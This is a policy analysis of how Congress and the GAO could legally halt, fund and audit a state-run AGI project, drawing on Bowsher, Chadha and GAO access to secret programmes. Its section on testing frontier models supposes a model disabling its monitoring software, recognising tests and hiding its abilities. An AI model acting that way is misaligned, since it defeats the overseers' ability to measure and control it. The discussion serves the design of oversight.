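| 1. The GAO orders the halt | No | Nothing in the draft, because the order would have no legal force |
| 2. The GAO certifies the failure and the President must halt | No | Nothing in the draft, because the certificate could not bind him |
| 3. The GAO reports and the President decides within 30 days | Yes | Nothing in the draft, though he would have to give his reasons |
| 4. Congress may halt by concurrent resolution | No | A joint resolution over his veto, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators |
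| 5. Funds expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews them after the GAO's report | Yes | A refusal by either house to pass the renewal |

The first draft fails on the reasoning of seven of the nine justices in *Bowsher*, because an officer whom Congress can remove would be applying a statute to the facts and giving an order that binds the executive. Justice White might have allowed it in 1986, since he thought the removal clause harmless, but *Slaughter* has made his position much harder to defend. An officer who can order a government project to halt exercises executive power, and so would generally have to be removable by the President.

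The order could also endanger the rest of the GAO's work, because a President might cite it as a reason to dismiss the Comptroller General. Congress could reduce that risk with a fallback clause, like the one in the 1985 Act, that specifies which provision the courts should strike down. A halt statute could send the GAO's findings to Congress as an ordinary report if a court finds the power to order a halt invalid.

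The second draft is very close to the law that the Court struck down. A test result replaces the deficit forecast and a halt replaces the spending cuts, but little else changes. The Comptroller General still finds a fact, interprets the statute and sends the President a document that the President has to obey. The Court struck down the 1985 procedure even though the President signed the final order, and there is no obvious reason why his signature would save this draft.

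Congress repaired the deficit law by moving the binding decision to OMB, and it could do something similar here. The project's director, whom the President can dismiss, would run the test and certify the result. The GAO would run the same test and publish any difference. If the director certified one escape in 100 tasks and the GAO found five, the committees would know to call the director as a witness. But the director could still certify a pass, and the project would continue until a court or Congress intervened.

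Under the third draft, the GAO reports the failure, and the President has 30 days either to halt the training or to explain in writing why it should continue. This is constitutional because the President makes the decision. The 1987 deficit law required OMB to give similar explanations. Congress would do better to put the duty on the project's director as well, because judges are very reluctant to issue orders to a President.

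The third draft also needs a rule for what happens if 30 days pass without a decision. If training may continue, the President can ignore the report and risk only embarrassment. Congress could instead require training to stop on the thirty-first day unless he signs a decision to continue. That version is probably valid too, since he can keep the project running with a signature. But it is easier to challenge in court, because a report by an agent of Congress would trigger the halt, and courts have allowed such delays for contracts under protest but not for Washington's airports.

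A safer trigger would be an action by the project itself. Congress could require the director to give notice of every large training run and wait 30 days before starting it, while the GAO tested the previous model. Federal law already requires the executive to notify Congress of large arms sales and wait before completing them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of the general procedural rules Congress sets for how agencies use their powers. The wait would be the same for every large run, so the GAO would not choose which ones to delay.

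The fourth draft, a halt by concurrent resolution, fails under *Chadha* because the President could not veto it. Congress had adopted nearly 300 legislative veto clauses in the 50 years to 1983, but the Court wrote that their popularity only sharpened its review. In *Bowsher*, Stevens explained why Congress could not use a concurrent resolution to set the budget cuts either. He quoted the House manual, which describes such a resolution as a way of expressing "fact, principles, opinions, and purposes", and cited an Alaskan ruling that a legislature may give advice by resolution but must pass a law to bind anyone outside it.

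Congress could still use a concurrent resolution to say that the project ought to stop, and a President might find that awkward to ignore. If it wanted a resolution with legal force, it could copy the 1985 fallback and require a quick vote on a joint resolution based on the GAO's findings. That would prevent a committee chair from blocking a vote, but the President could veto the resolution.

### Letting the money run out

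Under the fifth draft, the project's funding ends on a fixed date, say 30 June, and the GAO must report its test results by 31 May. Congress then renews the funding or lets it lapse. The report has no legal effect, since the funding ends on 30 June whether the model passed or failed. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, and Congress is free not to pass one.

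An expiry date also means that the project's supporters have to win a vote to continue it. Opponents could defeat a renewal with 218 representatives, if everyone votes, whereas overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house. In the Senate, 41 members could usually prevent a vote on renewal by refusing to end the debate. A President who wanted to continue would have to persuade Congress that the test results were acceptable, or that the project was worth the risk.

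Congress would have to keep the GAO's findings from controlling the money directly. If the statute released the money only when the Comptroller General certified that the project had passed, that certificate would have the same constitutional defect as one the President had to obey. The power of the purse would not cure it. The 1985 Act dealt only with spending, and White argued in his 1986 dissent that setting the level of spending was "peculiarly legislative", but the majority still struck down the Comptroller General's role.

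Congress also could not let a committee release the money. Stevens cited a 1929 case in which New York's highest court objected to letting legislators approve how officials divided up a lump sum. A payment that required a committee chair's signature would break the same rule.

The companies that supply computing power for the Genesis Mission could also offer to keep a project running at their own expense, and a department might try to transfer unspent funds to it. The statute would have to forbid the project to use money appropriated by any other law or to accept free services. Officials may keep working without an appropriation in emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property. A President could claim that stopping the project would create such an emergency, so Congress would need to say whether the emergency exception applied.

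Some spending should continue whatever happens, because the project would hold model weights, the files of numbers that contain what a model has learned. Anyone who stole them could run the model. Congress could fund guards, secure storage and an orderly shutdown separately from training, and let only the training money lapse.

An expiry date is a strong tool only if members are willing to use it. Congress often renews funding for many departments in a single large bill shortly before a shutdown deadline, so members who wanted to stop the project might also have to vote against paying soldiers. A separate bill would make the choice clearer, but the next Congress could merge it with others again.

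### A certificate that leaves nothing to judge

*Bowsher* left open whether a task that binds others but needs no judgement is executive. Congress might try to make certification a task of this kind. The statute would list all 100 tasks and fix the model's settings, the number of attempts and the scoring program. A GAO employee would start the program and copy the score.

Under Burger's opinion, such a certificate has some chance of being upheld, but not a good one. Although the GAO employee would exercise no judgement, the President would still have to obey the result. A court could also decide, as *Chadha* suggests, that once Congress has passed the law, it may not have its own agent apply it, however simple the work.

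The certificate might do better under Stevens's reasoning. He stressed that the Comptroller General was not "merely a clerk", and if the officer really were a clerk, Congress would have made all the policy itself, in a bill that both houses passed and the President could veto. Only two justices took Stevens's view, however, and none of the 1986 justices is still on the Court, so a careful drafter would assume that the certificate fails.

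Writing such a test would also be difficult. Suppose the model switches off the monitoring software for two seconds to install an update that a user asked for. Someone would have to decide whether that counts, which model to test if the project has trained six versions, and whether a model that refuses a task has passed the test or avoided it. Congress could answer these questions in the statute, but engineers would keep finding new ones, and the GAO would be interpreting the law each time it answered one.

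If Congress did remove all judgement from the test, it would hardly matter who signed the certificate. Anybody with the program and the model could check the number, so the project's director could certify it and the GAO could expose a false certificate the same day. Congress would most want its own agent to sign when the test required judgement, but *Bowsher* clearly forbids that.

### If the project is military

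If an AGI project were military, the President would have a further argument against orders from an agency of Congress. As commander of the armed forces, he could say that an order to halt the project interferes with his command as well as with the execution of a statute. Any task the agency could not do for a civilian project would also be barred for a military one.

It is less clear that the military setting would narrow the agency's role. The majority in *Bowsher* treated the defence half of the 1985 cuts no differently from the rest, which is a little evidence that it would not. Congress also has its own military powers, including the powers to raise armies and make rules for them, and audits, tests and reports would help it use those powers. Secrecy is a greater obstacle than the separation of powers, since the President can prevent the GAO from suing for foreign intelligence records.

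Letting funding expire has good military precedent. The Constitution forbids Congress to appropriate money for armies for more than two years at a time, although lawyers have generally read this limit narrowly and it might not cover a research project. In 1973 Congress barred the use of funds for American combat in and around Vietnam after 15 August. President Nixon had vetoed a stricter version in June but signed this one, though he might have refused to obey a direct order to stop the bombing.

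A concurrent resolution would work no better than in the civilian case. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress can use one to make the President withdraw troops from hostilities, but most lawyers have doubted since *Chadha* that this clause binds him.

### Proposals for oversight of AI

Recent proposals have mostly given binding decisions to the executive branch and advice to Congress's agencies. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would make large AI developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and undergo audits by outside organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would license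 the auditors. The GAO would evaluate how federal agencies adopt AI, look for laws that burden the industry and recommend changes, according to FedScoop.

That division fits *Bowsher*, since licensing an auditor is an executive act and recommending a change in the law is not. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* goes further and proposes that every frontier model (one of the most capable) should need a government licence based on independent audits. The licence would have to come from an official whom the President can dismiss. That is reasonable for a private company's model, but if the government built the model, the President's subordinates would be licensing the President's project.

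A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal could produce the same conflict within one department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers above a set level of computing power would have to submit their models before selling them. If that department also ran the AGI project, it would be testing its own work. Congress met a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1974 it split the commission's duties between two agencies.

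Proposals to strengthen Congress's own agencies are more modest. Several would revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Stevens named it in *Bowsher* as one of the agencies that served Congress in the same way as the GAO, so a revived OTA would face the same limits. The OTA was always small. A guide that Stevens quoted listed 130 employees at the OTA in 1982 and about 5,200 at the GAO.

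People on both the left and right have supported bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). *Artificial intelligence is on the march. But is government ready?*, from the centre-right think tank R Street Institute, lists the institute and Senator Elizabeth Warren among those who want a new OTA to advise on AI and other technologies. Zach Graves and Kevin Kosar made the case in a paper, according to R Street Institute's *Artificial things*. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats backed a request for $6 million to restart the office, and Representative Mark Takano planned to reintroduce a bill, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). That is less than one per cent of the GAO's budget.

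The GAO has already taken over part of the OTA's role. It set up a technology assessment team in 2019, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Kosar told the publication that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full substitute for the OTA. He also pointed out that the Constitution lets Congress make its support agencies as large as it likes. Size does not change what such an agency may do, though, so even a much larger one could not stop a training run.

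The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would give the GAO's technology team a permanent basis in statute. The commission argues that lawmakers need steadier access to experts. Its companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor in the legislative branch. Both bills concern expert advice, which Congress remains free to obtain under *Bowsher*.

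The nearest precedent for congressional oversight of a state-run technology is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977 and had nine members from each house. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee's members could not lawfully run reactors, but they could draft the laws that governed the commission. A joint committee could oversee an AGI project in the same way, with a technical agency of Congress reporting to it on what the models could do.

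### More control, less power

The more fully Congress controls an officer's appointment and removal, the less law that officer may execute:

| Officer | Who appoints | Who can remove | Power to execute the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an executive department | The President, with Senate consent | The President, for any reason | Yes |
| Comptroller General today | The President, with Senate consent | Congress, by joint resolution for a listed cause or by impeachment | No, though some contested powers remain in statute |
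| Comptroller General under H.R. 6517 | Congress | Congress, by concurrent resolution for a listed cause or by impeachment | No, and the contested powers would be harder to defend |
| Director of the Congressional Budget Office | The leaders of the two houses | Either house, by its own vote | No |

*H.R. 6517* (2025), introduced by Representative Ed Case of Hawaii, would let Congress appoint and remove the Comptroller General by concurrent resolution. A commission of members would recommend one person for both houses to appoint. The list of causes for removal would stay the same. Woodrow Wilson vetoed the 1920 bill because it allowed removal by concurrent resolution. Under H.R. 6517, no President could put his own deputy budget director in charge of the Government Accountability Office or protect a Comptroller General from removal by Congress.

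The bill would keep the statutory right to sue over withheld money, though *Buckley* would make that right even harder to defend. Congress would have a more trustworthy inspector for an AGI project, but the inspector could do little besides inspect. While Congress was deciding how to repair the deficit law, the GAO similarly warned in *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress should weigh the consequences carefully before changing the agency's relationship with either branch.

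*Slaughter* probably ruled out the middle option of an AI safety commission that could halt the project and whose members the President could dismiss only for cause. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, but Chief Justice Roberts supported the ruling with a remark she made as a professor in 2001, that insulating officials from the President tends to strengthen Congress's authority over them.

A body can still be fully independent of both branches, but only if it exercises no governmental power. Roberts cited an opinion by Justice Scalia that found no strict constitutional obstacle to such a "branchless" agency. An agency of this kind could test models and publish the scores, but it would have no authority to stop a training run.

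Congress can partly escape the trade-off by having its own agency inspect the project and a board inside the executive branch make the decisions. The President could dismiss the board's members, but the statute could set the terms on which the board acts. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules and supermajority votes among the options that *Slaughter* appears to leave open.

Suppose each release needs five votes from a seven-member board. If three members refuse after reading the GAO's test results, only four are in favour. The President can dismiss the three, but he still needs a fifth vote, and the Senate must confirm any replacement. Dismissals therefore cannot speed up a release unless the Senate cooperates.

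The arrangement works only for actions that cannot go ahead without the board's approval. If the board fell one vote short, a release would be blocked, but the board could not order a halt either. A President might also claim the right to make the decision himself, arguing that the members exercise his power, and *Slaughter* gives that claim some support. The Research Service warns that rules of this kind can make an agency slow or unable to act. The members would also depend on the GAO for an independent account of what the model had done.

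## How well a congressional auditor could inspect such a project

The GAO's record gives some idea of how well it could audit a state-run AGI project, inspect its records and test its models if Congress ordered it to and the courts upheld the law. Its staff have audited secret weapons programmes for decades, and departments eventually carry out most of its recommendations. But since 2025 several agencies and the White House have refused to answer the GAO's questions, and the GAO appears never to have tested a frontier AI model itself.

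### Access to secret programmes

The GAO's statutory right to records has no general exception for secret ones. Staff can read secret material if they have the right clearance and need it for their work. For example, GAO staff assess the costs, schedules and performance of the Pentagon's most secret aircraft, missiles and space systems, then brief the defence committees orally instead of publishing a report, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* (2026).

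Most members of Congress know even less about some of this work. The Pentagon reports each year to the defence committees on its special access programmes, which are restricted to people on an approved list. For the most sensitive ones, the Secretary of Defense can choose to tell only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

The intelligence agencies have separate rules on GAO access because they resisted the GAO for years. Kel McClanahan, a national security lawyer, quoted earlier testimony to House appropriators that this resistance had "greatly impeded GAO's work" for the intelligence committees. In 2010 Congress agreed that the rules needed clarifying but left the director of national intelligence to write them, after consulting the Comptroller General. The U.S. Code section *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021) now contains that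 duty.

The director's office issued the rules in ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011). Agencies must cooperate "to the fullest extent possible" and may not refuse merely because the intelligence budget pays for a programme. But the exceptions are wide:

- For reviews of core intelligence work, agencies generally withhold whatever falls under the congressional intelligence committees. Core work includes collecting and analysing intelligence, counterintelligence and intelligence funding.
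- Agencies never hand over information about sources, methods or covert action.
- The GAO gets no authority to audit certain confidential spending, including money that the CIA's director accounts for with his own certificate.

The head of each agency decides on requests, and the only appeal the directive describes is to more senior people in the same agency. The GAO resumed some intelligence work under these rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) cites the example of a 2014 Senate hearing on the agencies' contractors, where Senator Thomas Carper complained that "we do not have the full picture" of who they were.

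The GAO's access to an AGI project would therefore depend on which department ran it. If the Energy Department ran it, the ordinary rules would probably apply. If the National Security Agency ran it, the directive would apply, and officials could describe much of the project as core intelligence work. The directive also covers any office that the President designates as part of the intelligence community, so he could bring a project under it later. The director of national intelligence can amend the directive after consulting the Comptroller General. In late 2026 that director was Jay Clayton, who also headed the President's Super Intelligence Force. Congress could reduce the risk of the GAO losing access by guaranteeing that access in the law that created the project.

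### Refusals since 2025

In April 2025, Comptroller General Gene Dodaro told senators that the GAO was conducting 39 investigations of withheld money. Only three agencies had supplied the information the GAO needed, according to Senator Murray's office.

A month later Mark Paoletta, then general counsel of OMB, wrote in a letter that the budget office would cooperate as long as this did not "unduly impede" its work on the President's agenda. He objected that the GAO kept asking for records of internal deliberations, which OMB had refused to give it for decades, and complained that OMB had fewer than 500 employees to deal with about 50 open reviews. He also argued that section 717, the law on programme reviews, lets the GAO evaluate a programme's results but not a programme that officials are still carrying out.

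If Paoletta were right about section 717, the GAO could review a training run only after the project had built the model. His reading is weak, because section 712 lets the GAO investigate any use of public money and does not require it to wait for results. An agency that adopted his reading could still delay a review for months by arguing the point.

OMB also withheld the apportionment schedules, which control when agencies may spend the money Congress has given them. A 2022 law required OMB to publish the schedules, but in March 2025 OMB took down the website and declined to give them directly to the GAO, which has a statutory right to them. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a private watchdog group, sued, and a court ordered OMB to restore the site. An appeals court refused to suspend the order in August, and the GAO went back to using the data.

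GAO staff can sometimes review an agency without its help. The Institute of Museum and Library Services never answered their questions about withheld grants, so they used court cases, sworn testimony, a public spending database and the agency's website. They concluded in *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) that the agency had broken the law. NOTUS reported that GAO staff fell back on court filings, official notices and press releases when reviewing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

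The GAO used the same methods to study DOGE, with less success. GAO (2026), published in August, covered 206 people who had held DOGE posts in the Executive Office of the President. Nine agencies described the ethics and records training of 64 of them. Ten agencies supplied nothing, and the White House answered some questions but gave no documents or interviews, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*. The GAO wrote to Elon Musk at Tesla's headquarters and to a senior policy adviser at the company's Washington office. Somebody signed for each letter, but nobody replied. The GAO therefore could not establish how many of the 206 had received the training or disclosed their finances.

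A GAO spokeswoman said in August that the "vast majority" of agencies still cooperated, and its general counsel had said earlier that the agency was getting what it needed for most of its work. Nobody can check either statement, because the GAO doesn't count how many of its reviews run into refusals. At a staff meeting in May 2026, its leaders named five bodies as particularly uncooperative: OMB, the Small Business Administration, and the departments of Housing, Commerce and Education.

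Earlier administrations resisted too. President Biden's Education Department repeatedly delayed giving the GAO information until members of Congress intervened. When the GAO studied a senator's 11-month block on military promotions under Biden, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian leaders it approached would talk to it.

Agencies have refused GAO requests most firmly on matters close to the President's agenda, and a national AGI project would be one of those. GAO staff could not rely on public evidence instead, because a secret training run would leave no grant database or press release, and probably no court filings. If the project stopped answering questions, the GAO might be able to report only that fact.

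### The nuclear weapons programme

The closest parallel to a state-run AGI project is the nuclear weapons programme. The government owns the laboratories, contractors run most of them, and much of the technical detail is secret. The GAO has kept the programme's management on its list of high-risk areas since 1990.

In March 2009 the GAO reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains warheads, no longer knew how to make a secret material code-named Fogbank. The NNSA needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. It had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s, and almost everyone who understood the process had retired or left. The NNSA spent $69 million on the problem, which delayed the refurbishment by about a year.

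The GAO could evidently see a lot. Its report gave the code name, the cost, the delay and the reasons for the delay, but did not describe what Fogbank is or does. The GAO recommended schedules that left time for technical problems, and the NNSA broadly agreed.

The programme probably did not learn much. The NNSA later set out to produce at least 80 plutonium pits (warhead cores) a year by 2030. The GAO criticised the NNSA's planning in 2020, and in January 2023 it found that the NNSA still had no complete schedule or cost estimate that met good practice. Budget documents implied a cost of at least $18 billion to $24 billion. The NNSA has usually accepted such findings, and the work has usually continued whether or not the agency fixed the faults.

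Congress got a quicker result with a less secret weapon. In May 2024 the GAO reported that the Navy had begun building a new class of frigate before finishing the design. That July it gave congressional staff a fact sheet on whether the Navy could manage a seventh ship in 2025. Congress then provided about $1 billion less than the Navy had requested, the price of one frigate. The Pentagon also changed a secret programme after the GAO assessed its cost and schedule risks, and the GAO estimates that the change will save about $4 billion by 2028. Neither the programme's name nor the change is public, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

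The GAO examined management in these cases and did not test whether a warhead would work. The directors of the three weapons laboratories assess the stockpile's safety and reliability each year, and their conclusions go to the President. For a 2018 report on the cybersecurity of new weapons, the GAO likewise relied mainly on tests by the Pentagon's own teams, one of which had taken full control of a weapon system within a day. The GAO could audit an AGI project in this way only if the project had already run the right tests and kept the results.

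GAO investigators run some tests of their own. In 2007 they set up a bogus company and obtained a genuine licence for radioactive materials within 28 days. They could test an AGI project's security in a similar way, for example by having a fictitious contractor ask for a copy of the model.

### The GAO's staff and its work on AI

The GAO had 3,556 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2025 and total funding of about $924 million, including fees and reimbursements. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) asked the Senate for $910 million and expected it to support 3,210 staff, a tenth fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. The GAO's direct appropriation had been flat for two years while pay and health costs rose.

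The GAO's science and technology team has more than 100 people, or roughly 3 per cent of the staff. The agency's organisation chart for June (GAO 2026) also shows a chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, and an innovation lab. Since 2019 the GAO has finished or begun 44 technology assessments, eight of them with AI in the title. The others range from cloud seeding to fusion energy, so AI is one of many subjects this small team covers.

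In June 2021 the GAO published a framework for auditing AI. It lists questions and procedures for auditors on four subjects: how an agency governs an AI system, the data that go into it, how well it performs, and how the agency monitors it over time. The framework suits an audit of software that a department has bought to sort benefit claims, because the auditor can compare the results with what the department wanted. It predates ChatGPT and gives much less help with a general-purpose model that might hide what it can do.

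Most of the GAO's later AI reports cover how agencies use and buy the technology. In July 2025 it reported that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier, and that uses of generative AI had grown from 32 to 282. In January 2026 it found that the large agencies it examined were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

The GAO's April 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment comes closer to what Congress would need. The GAO described risks including unsafe systems and weak privacy, but found it hard to say anything definite about them because the technology was changing fast and developers did not disclose some key technical details. GAO auditors could demand those details from a government project, but they would then have to evaluate them.

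### What testing a frontier model would take

Auditors testing a model would first need to run enough trials. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring software in one of every 1,000 trials on average. A test with 100 trials has only about a 10 per cent chance of catching it. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditors need about 3,000 trials.

Computing power would not be the main obstacle. If each attempt takes two hours, 3,000 attempts take 6,000 hours, or two and a half days with 100 copies of the model running at once. If each copy needs eight chips, the whole test uses 48,000 chip-hours, less than a thousandth of what a project with 100,000 chips has in a month. Congress would have to multiply that by the number of dangers and model versions it wanted tested, but a fixed allowance of 1 per cent of the project's computing power would still be enough for a lot of testing.

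Finding the staff would be harder. They would have to design tasks that reveal dangerous abilities, check that the scoring program works, and notice when the model has found a way round the test. The GAO's 2026 budget provides about $221,000 per employee, including benefits. Sixty specialists at twice that cost would take about $26 million a year, or 3 per cent of the agency's budget. Federal pay limits would probably prevent such salaries unless Congress made an exception, and AI companies could still pay more.

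The auditors would also need the model's weights, because chatting with the model may not show what it can do. It may answer carefully because its developers trained it to refuse dangerous requests, or because it has recognised a test. With the weights, auditors could train a copy further to remove the refusals, or look for signs inside the model that it was holding back. They would also need the logs of earlier tests and the intermediate versions saved during training.

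Copying the model's weights to the GAO would create a second place from which they could be stolen. Inspectors could instead work on isolated machines at the project's own site, as long as the project's staff could not watch the tests and prepare the model for them. The inspectors would also need to confirm that the project released the model they had tested. They could do this by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the tested and released copies, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file.

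The GAO's audits can also be too slow. Its audit of DOGE's access to data took 18 months, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. A permanent office at the project would help. The GAO opened an office in Saigon during the Vietnam War to follow military spending and foreign aid. Inspectors based at the project could read each test result as it came in, though they might also come to see the project's staff as colleagues.

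### Who tests AI for the government now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, already tests AI models for the government. It began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. It has more experience testing frontier models than the GAO, but it depends on developers' consent, and its head works for the Secretary of Commerce, whom the President can dismiss.

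In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which each company promised to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company normally chooses and pays its external auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to upset the company. The President said he would name somebody to oversee the accord, but that person would answer to him.

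| Inspector | Answers to | Main weakness as an inspector of a state-run AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Secretary of Commerce, and through the Secretary the President | Would be testing its own superior's project |
| External auditors under the accord | Presumably the company that hires them | The accord covers companies, so the government would have to hire its own |
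| GAO | Congress | Has little experience of testing models and depends on the project for access |

The GAO could make up for some of its inexperience by using the methods of the Commerce Department centre and repeating a sample of its tests. It would then report to Congress even if the results embarrassed the White House.

### Recommendations and savings

The GAO measures its influence partly by the share of its recommendations that agencies carry out. That share was 77 per cent in fiscal 2025, against a target of 80, and 70 per cent in 2024. The two figures are not comparable, because in 2025 the GAO began allowing agencies five years instead of four. Past data suggested that the extra year alone would raise the rate to about 74 per cent. In 2022, agencies reached 77 per cent within four years.

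The rate gives every recommendation the same weight. In 2016 the GAO recommended minimum opening hours for student loan call centres, and the Education Department set them in October 2024. That helped borrowers and counts as a success, but an AGI project could not wait eight years to fix its monitoring software. The GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) gives a similar figure for its work on duplicated programmes, where Congress and agencies had fully dealt with 72 per cent of 2,148 items since 2011.

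The GAO's other headline figure is money. It claimed $62.7 billion in financial benefits for fiscal 2025, about $68 for every dollar spent on the agency. It counts a benefit in these steps:

1. An agency or Congress acts on a GAO finding, and the action is substantially complete.
2. GAO staff write a report showing that their work led to the action.
3. They estimate the money saved or raised, after subtracting the cost of the change. The estimate usually rests on figures from outside the GAO, such as the agency's own or the Congressional Budget Office's.
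4. The GAO can generally claim the benefit for up to five fiscal years.

Just over half of the 2025 total came from two pieces of older work. The Small Business Administration turned down $16.6 billion in ineligible or fraudulent pandemic loans after the GAO criticised its controls in 2021. Another $15.7 billion came from a 2022 change to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, on which the GAO had been making recommendations since 2002. Both savings look real, but the GAO decides how much credit it deserves, and the Small Business Administration might have tightened its checks anyway.

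These figures are weak evidence of how well the GAO would do with an AGI project. The GAO acknowledges that it cannot credibly put a value on many of its benefits, including better national security. If one of its recommendations prevented the theft of model weights, the GAO would probably count this among its "other benefits". It counted 1,295 of these in 2025, including a new test for pedestrian safety.

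Congress also has to pay attention. Committees asked GAO executives to testify 46 times in fiscal 2025, about half the agency's target of 90, partly because committees have been holding fewer hearings. The GAO spends 96 per cent of its audit effort on work that Congress has requested or required. If no committee asked about the AGI project, an audit of it would have to compete for the remaining 4 per cent. A statute permanently requiring the GAO to audit the project would prevent that, and would also make it harder to dismiss an audit as a request from the minority party alone.

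### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

From 1946 to 1977 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw a secret technology far more closely than the GAO normally can. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee informed without waiting for questions. The GAO, by contrast, has to know enough to ask for a record, and then has to pursue the agency if the agency withholds it.

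The committee could also send bills to the floor of both houses, unlike other joint committees, and it came to control the annual authorisation of the commission's spending. Officials who hid something from it risked losing funding or legal authority.

The committee sometimes used its position to investigate. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement", partly over uranium missing from a laboratory. After weeks of hearings, the committee's majority rejected the charge. In 1957 the committee held public hearings on radioactive fallout, where scientists openly disagreed about a danger the commission had played down.

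More often the committee pushed the commission to build faster. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed. Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, pressed President Truman to go ahead, and Truman did in January 1950. The committee later championed nuclear power just as strongly. In the early 1970s, scientists outside the government led the challenge over whether reactors' emergency cooling would work. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and gave its work to other committees.

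The members of a joint committee on AGI might similarly come to want the project to succeed, especially if they thought China was ahead. GAO auditors would have less reason to, since their careers would not depend on the project. But the GAO would lack a joint committee's power over money. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had only a small staff, so it relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories for technical facts.
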